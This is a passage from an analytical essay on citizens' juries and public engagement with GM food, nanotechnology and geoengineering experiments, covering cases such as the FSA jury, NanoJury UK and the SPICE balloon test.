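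DFID provided between 60 and 70 per cent of IDS's income at the time, and about 18 per cent of the other institute's. The authors call the removal censorship, but they were in open conflict with their own directors, so their account of the motives warrants some caution. In *Reflections on the e-forum and Prajateerpu report* (2003), DFID India replied that the department did not wholly endorse highly industrialised farming and that the report had misrepresented the department.

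Critics also complained that the organisers had not chosen the jurors at random, that the videos were biased and that the authors were not independent. Some of these criticisms are fair. The researchers used community workers to find poor, articulate farmers without close ties to campaign groups or political parties. But the organisers also wanted people who could campaign afterwards, and they write that every juror had some involvement with a community group. The oversight panel, chaired by a retired chief justice of India's Supreme Court, included an official from the Dutch development agency that had paid 65 per cent of the costs.

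The organisers replied that members of the oversight panel had checked the video scripts, and that DFID and the World Bank had turned down invitations to take part, and so the chance to correct any bias. The development researcher John Gaventa argued that it was legitimate to choose farmers who were able to act on the results, as long as the organisers were open about it. He also wondered whether anyone would have questioned the method if the jurors had approved the plan.

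He may be right about the critics' motives, but that does not make the jury representative. Prajateerpu is good evidence that poor farmers could question experts effectively and that some had strong, well-argued objections, but it does not show how many farmers in a state of more than 70 million people shared them. Campaigners used the verdict widely, but India still approved its first GM crop, an insect-resistant cotton that the jury had opposed, in the same month that Mrs Anjamma spoke in London.

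### The Food Standards Agency's jury, 2003

Two months before GM Nation? began, Britain's Food Standards Agency (FSA) held a citizens' jury on the question "Should GM foods be available to buy in the UK?" The agency broadcast the hearings online and hired a research company, Opinion Leader Research, to recruit the jurors and run the event (Food Standards Agency, 2003). The 15 jurors were a cross-section of the population of Slough, a town west of London, and included a taxi driver, an accountant and a minister of religion. They heard from Friends of the Earth, Bayer, Sainsbury's and the Consumers' Association, among others.

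After three days of hearings and two hours of deliberation, the jurors voted 9 to 6 that GM food should be available. FoodNavigator's *FSA jury finds GM foods 'not guilty'* (2003) reports that their main reasons were confidence in the safety measures, freedom of choice and a wish not to fall behind other countries. All 15 wanted GM products clearly labelled and monitored.

The jury had also agreed unanimously that farmers should not grow GM crops in Britain until there had been more time to understand the long-term effects on the environment. The agency's press release did not mention this, and said only that "a number of jurors" had concerns about the environment, among other things. GeneWatch UK's *Food Standards Agency hides unanimous findings of citizens' jury* (2003) accused the agency of spin. GeneWatch's director, Sue Mayer, had been one of the witnesses.

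The agency replied in The Grocer that every juror had agreed the wording of the release and that the full conclusions were in board papers on its website. Growing crops was also outside its remit. Those are reasonable points, but anyone who read just the release would have thought that only some jurors were worried, when all of them wanted a delay. The call for a delay was the jury's most relevant finding, because ministers were about to decide whether farmers could grow the crops.

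The agency's own Consumer Committee, whose report is in GMWatch's *FSA slated by its Consumer Committee* (2003), was also unhappy. It doubted that a single jury was the right method and complained that nobody had consulted it beforehand. The board accepted the complaint about consultation. It sent ministers its advice on consumer views and gave the GM Nation? organisers a copy. There is no sign that the jury affected ministers' decisions in 2004, when they followed the results of the field trials.

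The 9 to 6 vote looks very different from the overwhelming refusal to eat GM food on the GM Nation? forms, but the two questions were different. A person who would never eat GM food may still think other people should be free to buy it. The jury's demand for more time fits the doubts about long-term effects that MORI found in its national survey that year.

Two other juries, with 30 members between them, sat in Newcastle upon Tyne and St Albans that year. Newcastle University ran them with money from the Consumers' Association, Greenpeace, the Co-operative Group and Unilever. *GM moratorium 'should continue'* reports that both wanted the halt to commercial growing to continue, which was close to the FSA jury's unanimous view. But they disagreed with the FSA jury about food. According to Greenpeace's *GM jury calls for moratorium on crops*, they concluded that GM food should not be on sale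 because too little was known about its effects on health.

### Whether having a say makes people accept a decision

The four panels differed most in who controlled them and who had to act on their advice.

| Panel | Who chose the members | Who set the question | Who had to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, 1976 | City manager | City manager | Health commissioner and city council |
| Consensus conference, 1994 | Organisers, from volunteers | The panel | Nobody |
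| Prajateerpu, 2001 | University researchers, through community groups | Organisers, but jurors could write their own plan | Nobody |
| FSA jury, 2003 | Research company | The agency | The agency, which then advised ministers |

Advocates of engagement often hope that people will accept a decision more readily if they have had a say in it, even when it goes against them. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a task with a target to meet. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some could speak only afterwards, when it was too late to affect it, and the rest had no say. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late thought it fairer than the students with no say did.

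This suggests that people value a hearing for its own sake, but being heard doesn't always satisfy them. Robert Folger and colleagues (1979) reported a "frustration effect" in *Effects of "Voice" and Peer Opinions on Responses to Inequity*. People who gave their opinion, got an unfair result anyway and learnt that others also thought it unfair were more dissatisfied than people who hadn't been asked. Those conditions are common in a public controversy, where anyone who feels ignored can easily find others who agree.

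These experiments were small and had low stakes. Political scientists have since run larger ones that are closer to public decisions. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* that a fair procedure makes people somewhat more willing to accept a decision, but that getting the decision they wanted matters far more. If that is right, a well-run jury will win over few committed opponents of a GM crop that the government then approves.

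Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023) tested how people react when a government consults citizens and then rejects their advice. In their survey experiment, *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?*, 3,102 people in Belgium read about a decision that politicians had made either on their own or after a citizens' panel had advised them. People expressed more support for the political system when the government followed the panel's advice than when there had been no panel, and less when it rejected the advice. This suggests that a government that does not intend to consider a panel's advice would do better not to ask for it, though the case was imaginary and a real government might soften the effect by explaining its reasons.

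A jury in northern England shows the same thing on a small scale. In Wakeford, Murtuja and Bryant's contribution to *Shorts*, its organisers say that 20 residents of a town chose to look at how the police dealt with young people's drinking and drug use. The residents presented their report to the council leader in person. Four years later the council had not contacted them, and they doubted that it had ever meant to work with them. The organisers partly blame themselves for setting up the jury without involving local groups that the council took seriously.

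### Whether a jury's verdict reaches the wider public

Deliberation can change jurors' minds, but a verdict alone does not show that it has. Even when jurors do change their minds, there is no reason to expect the rest of the population to do the same, because they have not heard the evidence.

The FSA jury had an unusually public setting, but only a little over 1,000 people watched the live broadcast of its verdict. Prajateerpu got national television coverage in India and articles in the British press, but nobody measured whether it changed opinion in either country. The Cambridge board may have had more effect on residents, because it met in a small city where many of them were already following the local dispute.

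The best evidence that a panel can influence people outside it comes from Oregon, and concerns ballot measures rather than gene technology. Since 2010 the state has gathered panels of about two dozen voters for several days to examine a proposed law. It prints each panel's one-page statement in the official pamphlet it sends to every household with a registered voter. John Gastil and colleagues (2018) studied the first year in *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review*. In an online experiment, people who read the panel's statement on a measure for longer prison sentences became less likely to support it. The measure still passed, probably in part because many voters never read the statement.

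Oregon's approach had an advantage over the GM panels because its statement reached voters directly when they were about to vote. Taylor's televised jury would have had a large audience but no vote to inform, so its effect on public opinion would have been less certain.

### What critics say about juries

The most common objection is that a jury is too small to represent the public, as the FSA verdict illustrates. If the British public would have split evenly after hearing the same evidence, a random jury of 15 would still have produced at least nine votes in favour about 30 per cent of the time. If only 40 per cent of the public would have voted yes, it would have done so about 10 per cent of the time. The verdict therefore does not show which side most of the public would have taken. The unanimous findings are stronger evidence, because a jury of 15 is unlikely to agree unanimously on something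 that a large minority of the public would reject.

Defenders reply that juries are meant to show what people think, and why, once they know more about a subject, which a poll of people who have given it little thought cannot do. This argument supports taking a jury's reasons and conditions seriously, but it does little to justify a headline about a narrow vote. Organisers can reduce the problem by running several juries on the same question and putting the arguments and points of agreement before the vote count in their reports.

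Others doubt that lay people can follow technical evidence. Wakeford and Pimbert cite research on criminal and civil trials, in which juries and judges reached the same verdict in 75 to 80 per cent of cases, with similar agreement in complex cases. The comparison is loose, because trials usually decide what happened, while citizens' juries may consider questions such as the future of farming. The Cambridge board is more relevant, because its members mastered the safety rules for a new field well enough that scientists on both sides praised them.

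The hardest objection to answer is that the sponsor controls the result by choosing the question and the witnesses. In an extract reprinted in *Shorts*, Newcastle University researchers criticised the FSA for having no oversight panel and quoted a witness who had predicted a "yes" from the wording of the question alone. The agency replied that it was independent and that letting jurors set their own agenda was not good practice.

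Opinion Leader Research, the company that ran the FSA jury, faced a similar complaint in 2007 about meetings on nuclear power that it ran for the government. Greenpeace and 20 senior academics said the material linked nuclear power to fears about climate change to win support. One participant said a film had played "doom-ridden music" over opposing views. The company denied bias and said its work met the highest professional standards.

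Organisers usually try to protect a jury's independence by putting opponents on an oversight panel and taking money from several sources, as in the two Newcastle juries. Neither measure protects it completely. The Newcastle researchers had criticised the FSA's jury, and two of their four funders, Greenpeace and the Consumers' Association, had criticised how GM food was handled. Prajateerpu had an oversight panel, several funders and a full video record, but people still disputed its independence, partly because the institutions it criticised had declined to participate.

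The FSA and Newcastle juries disagreed about whether shops should sell GM food. The questions, witnesses, sponsors and towns were all different, and any of these might explain the disagreement. With so few jurors, it could also be chance. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have had to give several juries the same question and witnesses, and change one thing at a time.

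## Nanotechnology: public engagement before the products arrived

The British lay panels of 2003 discussed GM food four years after supermarkets had dropped it. Ministers and scientists hoped to hold the public discussion of nanotechnology while few products were on sale. Nanotechnology became the main test of this approach, known as upstream engagement.

Nanotechnology is the making and handling of materials at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The chemical and electrical properties of a substance can change at that size, which is why engineers hope to use nanotechnology in medicines, solar cells and new materials. For the same reason, safety tests on the ordinary form of a substance may not show what its nanoparticles do in the lungs or in a river. The word covers so many unrelated kinds of work that specialists often prefer the plural, "nanotechnologies".

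### Why officials feared "the next GM"

In 2000 the United States launched a national nanotechnology research programme that soon cost about $1 billion a year, and other governments increased their own spending. The ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation known for campaigning against corporate control of GM crops, then turned to nanotechnology. According to *Democratic technologies?* (Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday, 2007), a review of British public engagement on the subject, the group first called in 2002 for a moratorium on the use of manufactured nanoparticles in research and new products. In its 2003 report *The Big Down*, quoted by Kearnes and colleagues, the group asked governments to "declare an immediate moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials" and to start a worldwide review of their effects.

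Other warnings were more lurid. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could copy themselves and smother the world in "grey goo", a scenario he later disowned. *See-through Science* (Wilsdon and Willis, 2004), a pamphlet for the think tank Demos, listed the novelist Michael Crichton and the Prince of Wales, who had attacked GM food in 1998, among the sceptics. It noted that the ETC Group worried less about grey goo than about the health effects of nanoparticles and who would control the technology.

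Wilsdon and Willis wrote that policy-makers and scientists were "desperate" to stop nanotechnology becoming the next GM. One reason was economic, as the ten-year strategy the government published in 2004 relied on science for growth. In it, ministers promised to hold public debate "upstream", before technologies were ready for use and public scepticism might hold them back. Officials also had a British example to copy in the public discussion of human embryo research, which had begun with the Warnock committee in the 1980s and kept pace with the science. Many people thought it had worked where the GM debate had failed.

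Kearnes and colleagues doubted the value of comparing nanotechnology directly with GM, because the two technologies come from different disciplines and differ greatly in scope. They thought the useful lesson from GM was about how regulators treat a technology in its early years.

### The case for asking early

In the summer of 2003 the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology, including its social and ethical implications. The academies put an environmentalist, a social scientist and a consumer advocate on the working group alongside professors of science and engineering. They published the evidence they received and commissioned a survey and two public workshops. In the survey, 29 per cent had heard of nanotechnology and 19 per cent could offer some definition of it. Those who could define it were mostly hopeful. People at the workshops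 were enthusiastic about the benefits but worried about long-term risks and control.

The academies published their findings on 29 July in the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004). They argued that nanotechnology was still upstream, because nobody had settled its direction, its social effects were uncertain and most people had no fixed opinion of it. They wanted public debate to begin before "deeply entrenched or polarised positions appear". They also called for research on how nanoparticles affect health and the environment, and for rules to control exposure to them.

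In the six months after the report, Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon interviewed 24 people involved in the debate for *Moving engagement “upstream”?* (2007). Several campaigners, social scientists and science communicators had expected the inquiry to bury the subject, because of how the academies had approached GM crops and nuclear power. A number of them changed their minds when they saw who was on the working group. Pidgeon had been a member of the group, so he was not a neutral observer. Still, the interviews are some evidence that experts can repair a reputation for arrogance by changing who takes part, at least among people who follow the subject closely enough to notice.

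Wilsdon and Willis went further than the academies. They argued that British officials now consulted the public, but mainly about risk. They wanted people to ask why a technology was needed, who owned it and who would benefit, while the answers could still affect research. They also wanted scientists and funders to explain the visions of the future behind their spending. For example, the US National Science Foundation looked forward to "brain-to-brain interaction" in one report, and Wilsdon and Willis asked who had chosen such a goal when more than a billion people lacked safe water. They praised the academies' report, but complained that it treated public involvement as one part of a plan that experts had already made.

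The pamphlet also said that previous attempts at early engagement had rarely had any link to the choices of scientists, companies or policy-makers. It quoted a description of the 1994 British consensus conference as having happened "in a political cul-de-sac". The exercises that followed, some of which Demos ran itself, can fairly be judged by whether they had such a link.

The argument for upstream engagement rested more on the failure over GM than on evidence that early debate prevents controversy. Nanotechnology was also less new than the word "upstream" suggests. The British government had supported research in the field since the mid-1980s, and manufacturers were already selling products that they said used it.

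### NanoJury UK, 2005

In early 2005 the government agreed to support public dialogue on nanotechnology, although Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon noticed that its reply to the academies did not use the word "upstream". That August it published a programme of ten activities. Only three had government funding, and the other seven were separate projects that officials thought relevant. Gavelin and colleagues reviewed six British projects, and the table shows how much they differed.

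| Project | What people did | Who took part | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoJury UK | Heard witnesses and wrote recommendations | 16 residents of Calderdale, West Yorkshire | £45,000, plus volunteers' time |
| Small Talk | Attended 20 lectures, debates and other events | More than 1,200 people, mostly with an interest in science | £49,900 |
| Nanodialogues | Met in workshops and focus groups on four different questions | Small groups in England and Zimbabwe | £210,000 |
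| Nanotechnology, Risk and Sustainability | Met in focus groups, after which some met scientists | Five groups chosen by demographic criteria | £226,000 |
| Citizen Science @ Bristol | Debated, played a card game and voted on research | School students | Not available |
| Democs | Played a card game about policy | Anyone who obtained the game | £10,000 to £20,000 or more per game |

The idea for NanoJury UK came from Doug Parr of Greenpeace and Mark Welland, who ran a nanoscience centre at Cambridge University. The Guardian was a partner, and a research centre at Newcastle University ran the sessions. The organisers found jurors through the electoral roll and community workers. Gavelin and colleagues count 16 jurors. Jasber Singh, a researcher on the project, says the team recruited 25, so some may have dropped out.

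In the first half of the jury, jurors spent eight evenings on a subject they chose themselves, young people and crime in their area. In the second half, they spent ten sessions, about 25 hours in all, on nanotechnology. Singh writes in *The UK Nanojury as ‘upstream’ public engagement* that jurors helped to find witnesses for the first half, while the organisers alone chose the witnesses on nanotechnology. In his view, this left jurors largely passive in the half that was supposed to influence science policy.

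NanoJury UK's *Our provisional recommendations* records support for testing and labelling manufactured nanoparticles as if they were new substances, for more openness about public spending, and for putting public money into long-term health and environmental problems. The jurors did not ask for a ban. Ideas with only weak support included reducing ethical controls and red tape, and having phone companies ration customers' use. Jurors thought rationing was fairer than higher prices after hearing about the debts of poor communities in Uganda.

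When jurors presented the results in London that September, they said that learning about nanotechnology had not made them more negative, according to NanoJury UK (2005). But some jurors had felt patronised by some of the nanotechnology witnesses, whereas the witnesses on young people had generally spoken to them as equals. Only a minority of jurors answered the organisers' follow-up question about this, so it is unclear how many agreed. Still, the jurors who felt patronised belonged to a jury that broadly supported the technology, so feeling patronised evidently does not always turn people against what the expert is describing.

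The Department of Trade and Industry promised to respond to the recommendations, but Singh later reported that it had not responded or explained why not. Guests at the London event had already found that no part of government considered itself responsible for the jury's broader questions, such as the direction of research spending. Parr added in *NanoJury UK* that neither the jurors nor anyone on the expert panel overseeing them could give an overview of what Britain was spending on nanotechnology and why.

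There is therefore no sign that the West Yorkshire jury changed a government decision. One of its requests was later met in part. European Union law has required labels on nano-ingredients in cosmetics since 2013 and in food since 2014. But legislators wrote those rules years after the jury met, and there is no reason to credit the jury for them.

Few people heard about the jury either. In *Nanojury UK*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, Richard Jones discussed the lack of press interest. Jones, a physicist at Sheffield University who chaired the group behind Gavelin and colleagues' review, suspected that a different verdict would have had much more coverage.

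### The Nanodialogues and the review of 2007

Demos and Lancaster University ran the four Nanodialogues between May 2005 and autumn 2006, each with an institution that might use the results. In the Environment Agency dialogue, 13 people from east London considered whether to clean contaminated land with nanoparticles, and some of them took their recommendations to the environment department. In the dialogue with two research councils, members of the public and scientists discussed how far the public should influence the councils' decisions. In Zimbabwe, Demos and the charity Practical Action brought politicians and officials together with people from two communities to ask whether nanotechnology could help provide clean water. In the Unilever dialogue, focus groups in London and Newcastle discussed the use of nanotechnology in hair products, oral care and food.

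Gavelin and colleagues explain that, in the work with the Environment Agency and the research councils, the recommendations mainly served to summarise the discussion and give participants some ownership of it. The organisers did not primarily intend them for decision-makers, although this design looks like an answer to the complaint that earlier exercises had no link to decisions. It is hard to identify a decision on land, water or shampoo that changed as a result.

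The review came from the Nanotechnology Engagement Group, which the charity Involve set up in 2005 with the government's science office and Cambridge University. Gavelin and colleagues found that the projects had produced useful messages about public concerns and had helped scientists and lay people lose some of their preconceptions about each other. They listed the lack of "meaningful connections between public engagement and institutional decision-making" among the challenges, and recommended that institutions respond formally to each exercise and explain what they would and would not take forward. Because the group included people who had organised the projects, its praise deserves some caution, but its admission of weak links to policy is more persuasive.

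The review also found that recruitment affected the results. People who came to Small Talk because they liked science were more supportive than people recruited by other projects, which paid them to attend and didn't tell them the subject in advance. Open invitations had drawn opponents to GM Nation?, but in 2005 most of the people who cared enough about nanotechnology to come were enthusiasts.

### The nanomedicine dialogue of 2008

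In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which had been a partner in the Nanodialogues, was preparing to invite research proposals on nanotechnology in healthcare. Before it settled the terms, it paid for workshops in several parts of Britain where a few dozen people compared possible medical uses.

The participants gave priority to preventing disease and detecting it early, and they liked technologies that would give patients more control over their health. They were less keen on devices that would diagnose an illness and treat it automatically. The council used these preferences, along with advice from scientists and doctors, to decide what the call for proposals should cover.

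Of all the British exercises on nanotechnology, this one has the best claim to have changed a decision, because the council consulted the public before deciding how to spend its money. *When it pays to ask the public*, published by Jones in *Nature Nanotechnology* that year, defended the approach, but Jones was advising the council on nanotechnology, so his is an insider's account. The size of the effect is uncertain. Doctors may well have preferred early diagnosis too, and only a draft of the funding call from before the workshops could show what the public's views added.

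### The French national debate, 2009 to 2010

France chose a much bigger format. A law of August 2009 called for a public debate on nanotechnology, and the government assigned it to the National Commission for Public Debate, which usually organises hearings on projects such as roads, railways and power lines. The commission scheduled 17 meetings around the country between October 2009 and February 2010.

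Protesters disrupted many of the meetings, shouting until the organisers gave up. The organisers cancelled some meetings and moved part of the discussion online. The best-known opponents were a Grenoble group called Pièces et Main d'Œuvre, who argued that the debate was a sham and that taking part meant accepting the technology. Grenoble's large nanotechnology centre, Minatec, had opened in 2006 amid demonstrations.

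The protesters had a reasonable case that the government had already decided to develop nanotechnology. In May 2009, five months before the first meeting, it launched Nano-INNOV, a €70 million plan to help French industry exploit the technology. The ministries behind the debate asked the public how to support, monitor and regulate the field, but not whether to develop it.

The debate also deserves little credit for the policy that followed. Since 2013 France has required companies to declare the nanoparticles they make, import or distribute, in the first national register of its kind in Europe. But the law that ordered the debate had already set that goal, so ministers had chosen the policy before the public meetings began.

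Consulting too late probably contributed to the French protests, but Pièces et Main d'Œuvre opposed the technology itself, and an earlier meeting with the same ministries might have gone no better. The British exercises avoided disruption partly because they were too small to attract protesters. A national debate gives opponents a large audience, which may be a good reason to hold one, but it also makes a calm discussion unlikely.

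### How information divided opinion

Satterfield, Kandlikar and colleagues (2009) combined the results of existing surveys in *Anticipating the perceived risk of nanotechnologies*. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), who discuss nanotechnology as a precedent in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, say the analysis covered 11 surveys in developed countries. People who expected more benefit than risk outnumbered those who expected more risk than benefit by about three to one, but about 44 per cent were unsure. People who knew more about nanotechnology tended to view it more favourably.

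The last result seems to support the deficit model, but the surveys could not show whether knowledge or enthusiasm came first. People who like new technology may read more about it, and in that case teaching everyone else would not make them equally enthusiastic. Satterfield and colleagues also warned that opinions held so loosely could change quickly, and that the surveys came from a period without controversy.

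Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2009) directly tested how information affects people's opinions in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*. More than 1,800 Americans took part, most of whom had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. The researchers measured their values with questions about authority, equality, individual freedom and collective responsibility. Some participants then gave their opinion of nanotechnology with almost no information, while others first read two short paragraphs, one about its possible benefits and one about its possible risks.

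Among people who did not read the paragraphs, about 61 per cent thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, whether they favoured free markets and traditional authority or equality and collective responsibility. Among those who read the same balanced text, 86 per cent of the first group and 23 per cent of the second thought so. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people used the information to reach the opinion that suited their values, with those who trusted business noticing the benefits and those who suspected it noticing the risks. They also argued that the few Americans who already knew about nanotechnology favoured it because of the kind of people they were, which would explain the pattern in the surveys.

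This was a stronger test than the surveys, because participants were randomly assigned to read the paragraphs or not. But it didn't test deliberation, since they read alone for a minute or two, without questioning witnesses or listening to people with different values. The percentages are also estimates for people with clear-cut values, and most people are less consistent. Still, the experiment is awkward for advocates of engagement, because it suggests that sending every household a balanced government leaflet about nanotechnology might have created the polarised positions that the academies wanted to avoid.

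### Why no large backlash came

Nanotechnology met some opposition, including the protests in France. In 2008 the Soil Association, which certifies much of Britain's organic food, barred manufactured nanoparticles from products it certifies. But no country had a backlash comparable to Britain's rejection of GM food.

Public engagement is unlikely to be the main reason nanotechnology avoided a backlash like the one against GM food. The British projects for which Gavelin and colleagues give attendance figures reached just over 1,300 people in total. About 20,000 attended the meetings of GM Nation?, which itself had no clear effect on national opinion. Engagement may have had an indirect effect by changing how experts behaved. The academies admitted that they did not know enough about nanoparticles and asked for research, whereas people in the GM focus groups had resented officials who denied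 uncertainty. The academies' openness could have removed one cause of resentment, but nobody has tested whether it did.

Low awareness is a more popular explanation for the lack of a backlash, but it is partly circular, because most people knew little about nanotechnology in the absence of a controversy. Low awareness can explain why people had no strong opinion, but not why no controversy arose. Few British shoppers knew much about GM soya in 1996 either, and there was still a backlash three years later.

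The products themselves are a better explanation. Early uses included clear sunscreens, stain-resistant fabrics and lighter sports equipment, whose advantages buyers could see, whereas GM soya had offered shoppers no such benefit. Medical uses promised better treatment. People reacted less favourably where the benefits were less obvious and they already distrusted the producer. Zhang and Dafoe cite research in which consumers who trusted the food industry less were more reluctant to buy food produced or packaged with nanotechnology.

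Many products also did not carry the word "nano", so shoppers often could not tell which ones to avoid. But a lack of labels had not protected GM soya, which was in most processed food and closely identified with one company, Monsanto. Nanotechnology was spread across many industries, with no single company for campaigners to target. When nano labels appeared on European cosmetics in 2013, no noticeable boycott followed.

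Chance may have mattered less than it seems, because nanotechnology had its own scare. In March 2006 about a hundred people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom sealant called Magic Nano, and some went to hospital. The manufacturer withdrew it, and the ETC Group repeated its demand for a moratorium. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment then found that the spray contained no nanoparticles. The story faded, perhaps because the spray was easy to avoid and the official explanation was plausible. A similar scare about a staple food, soon after an official failure like BSE, might not have faded.

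### Whether early engagement is premature or manipulative

Critics argued that people cannot usefully discuss a technology before anyone knows what it will do. The NanoJury gives this argument some support. Its recommendations ranged from solar power to leisure time, and Parr, who had started the jury, conceded that a reader might see in them "a mixture of the obvious and the implausible". Singh drew a different lesson, that it was a mistake to ask jurors for their opinion of futuristic science in isolation from their more urgent worries, such as crime and drugs.

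Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon replied that the uncertainty is a reason to ask early. Nobody can predict the effects, but even before there is a finished product, people can discuss which future they want, who should benefit and which parts of a technology might become hard to control later. The reply is convincing up to a point, but such general questions produce general answers, and a ministry can easily welcome a preference for socially useful research without changing what it funds.

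Other critics thought that engagement was a way to secure public acceptance. One academic told Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon that it could mean "manipulating people" by letting them have their say and then treating the matter as closed. A nanoscientist on the academies' working group said that new technologies need public acceptance or "they just won't take off", which gave the critics grounds for suspicion. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon feared that officials would merely start blaming public opposition on too little engagement instead of too little knowledge. One aim of the government's 2005 programme was to maintain public confidence.

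Jones's *The Stalinists of public engagement…* (Soft Machines) disputes the related charge that engagement merely helps governments avoid difficult decisions. A stronger reply is that the motives were mixed from the start. Greenpeace initiated and helped pay for the NanoJury to influence technology before political and economic commitments became strong, and it had no interest in making things easier for industry. An official who hopes for public acceptance may also learn something unwelcome, provided that somebody has to act on the result.

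The EPSRC workshops are the best answer to both objections. Participants compared specific uses of nanotechnology instead of judging the whole field, and the council had to write its call for proposals anyway. But the council had already decided to spend the money on nanotechnology, so participants could say which medical uses they preferred but not whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

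## Outdoor geoengineering experiments, 2011 to 2024

In 2010, two years after its workshops on nanomedicine, the EPSRC joined other British research councils in funding research on solar geoengineering. This means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space, for example by spreading fine particles in the stratosphere or spraying sea salt to brighten clouds over the ocean. It would reduce warming without removing the carbon dioxide that causes it, and might change rainfall in countries that had never agreed to its use.

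Between 2011 and 2024, researchers planned small outdoor tests in England, Sweden and California. None could have affected the climate, yet only one took place, and it lasted about 20 minutes.

### Why harmless tests met opposition

After the English test ran into trouble, researchers interviewed 12 people from campaign and aid groups, 11 scientists and six others about it. *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013) reports that interviewees broadly agreed the test posed no direct risk to the environment but was still contentious. "The purpose was the problem," one person said. Interviewees feared that each experiment would bring real use closer. Watson and Kuo had worked on the project. The team chose interviewees who would be critical but constructive, so the interviews explain the objections but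 don't show how common they were.

Unlike nanotechnology, geoengineering is defined by its purpose, so people immediately asked what the research was for. Stilgoe and colleagues point to E-PEACE, an outdoor experiment on cloud formation at about the same time. It was clearly relevant to geoengineering, but its researchers did not use the word, and it attracted less attention. If the label itself draws attention, researchers have a reason to avoid it.

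Some scientists wanted to exempt small experiments from special oversight. The lawyer Edward Parson and the physicist David Keith proposed letting research go ahead under existing rules if its physical effect fell below a threshold, and warned that heavy regulation would tempt researchers to mislabel their work. The English test would have fallen far below any such threshold, but this would not have addressed the objectors' concern, which was about intent rather than physical risk.

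### SPICE and its staged review

The English test was part of SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a £1.6 million project led by Matthew Watson, a volcano scientist at Bristol University. The team planned to hold up a hose with a helium balloon and pump 150 litres of water, about two bathtubs, to a height of one kilometre. They wanted to see how the balloon and hose moved in the wind, to help them design a 20-kilometre version that could carry particles to the stratosphere.

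The research councils knew the subject was sensitive, so they held back the money for the test until it had passed a "stage gate", a type of review companies use to decide at set points whether to continue with a new product. Richard Owen, who drew up the criteria, describes the process in *Solar Radiation Management and the Governance of Hubris* (2014). In June 2011 a panel of two social scientists, an atmospheric scientist, a balloon engineer and an adviser to an environmental group judged the test on five points.

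| What the team had to show | The panel's view |
|---|---|
| The test was safe and its main risks were under control | Passed |
| It complied with the relevant regulations | Passed |
| The team could explain the project's nature and purpose clearly, and had taken advice on this | More work needed |
| The team had described possible future uses and their effects, and would keep them under review | More work needed |
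| The team had ways to learn what the public and interested groups thought of those uses | Public part met, interested groups still to be consulted |

The evidence on public views came from workshops with 32 people in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham, which Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues describe in *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (2013). Recruiters told people only that they would discuss responses to climate change. Over a day and a half, participants learnt about four kinds of geoengineering and put their own questions to an engineer from the project. Almost all were willing to let the test go ahead if it was safe and the team was open about it, but very few were comfortable with putting particles in the stratosphere. One asked why anyone would work on a delivery system before knowing whether the technique worked.

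The sample was tiny, and most participants had never heard of geoengineering. *Crafting a public for geoengineering* argues that, without a lively public debate to draw on, organisers of such events had to construct the subject from scratch for the people they consulted. The workshops still influenced the review panel, which asked the team to use the findings when planning how to inform people near the site and to keep the wider ethical questions under review.

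The research councils told the panel at the start that it could not debate whether they should have funded SPICE. Owen thinks the process would have been better and more legitimate if the councils had applied the same criteria when they chose which projects to fund.

### Who stopped the SPICE test

On 26 September 2011, a few weeks before the planned launch, the councils postponed the test so that the team could consult interested groups. The same day they received a letter from more than 50 campaign and civil society organisations, which called the project a dangerous distraction from cutting emissions and demanded that the councils cancel it. The letter probably did not cause the postponement, because in June the panel had already asked for more consultation, although the councils may have known that opposition was growing.

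In the discussions that followed, Watson learnt the details of a patent application for the balloon and hose. Peter Davidson, a consultant, had filed it before SPICE was proposed, and it named two of the project's engineers as inventors. Accounts differ on how widely it was known. *Geoengineering trial cancelled*, an article in The Conversation by members of the SPICE team, says that the funders knew of the potential conflict of interest before they awarded the grant, but that some of the team did not know the details. An internal review by the EPSRC found no evidence that anyone had broken its rules.

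The team called off the test in May 2012. On his blog, The Reluctant Geoengineer, Watson gave three reasons (*Testbed news*, 2012): there were no international rules for such research, the patent had caused "significant discomfort", and proper consultation would delay the results until they were too late to be useful to the project. He thought the test "somewhat premature" but said that many colleagues disagreed. One of them was probably Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer named on the patent, who told Physics World (*Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*) that the funder had taken a very long time and "we've had enough of waiting". Pidgeon and colleagues thought the patent was the main reason for the cancellation.

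These accounts are compatible. The review caused a delay, during which the patent came to light and the test lost much of its value. Engagement therefore changed the outcome, though hardly as its designers intended, since the public workshops had favoured going ahead. Campaigners had at most an indirect influence. According to Physics World, some of the team worried that opponents would use the patent against the project.

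### SCoPEx and the Saami Council

Harvard University's SCoPEx project planned to release a little calcium carbonate from a balloon 12 miles up. Its lead researcher, Frank Keutsch, said this would release fewer particles than a Boeing 747 does in a minute of flight, according to *An Indigenous Group's Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*. The first flight, due in June 2021 from the Swedish Space Corporation's base at Kiruna in northern Sweden, would only have tested the balloon and its equipment. Opponents saw it as a step towards releasing particles, an objection set out in Geoengineering Monitor's *Letter to the Swedish government on planned SCoPEx test flight*.

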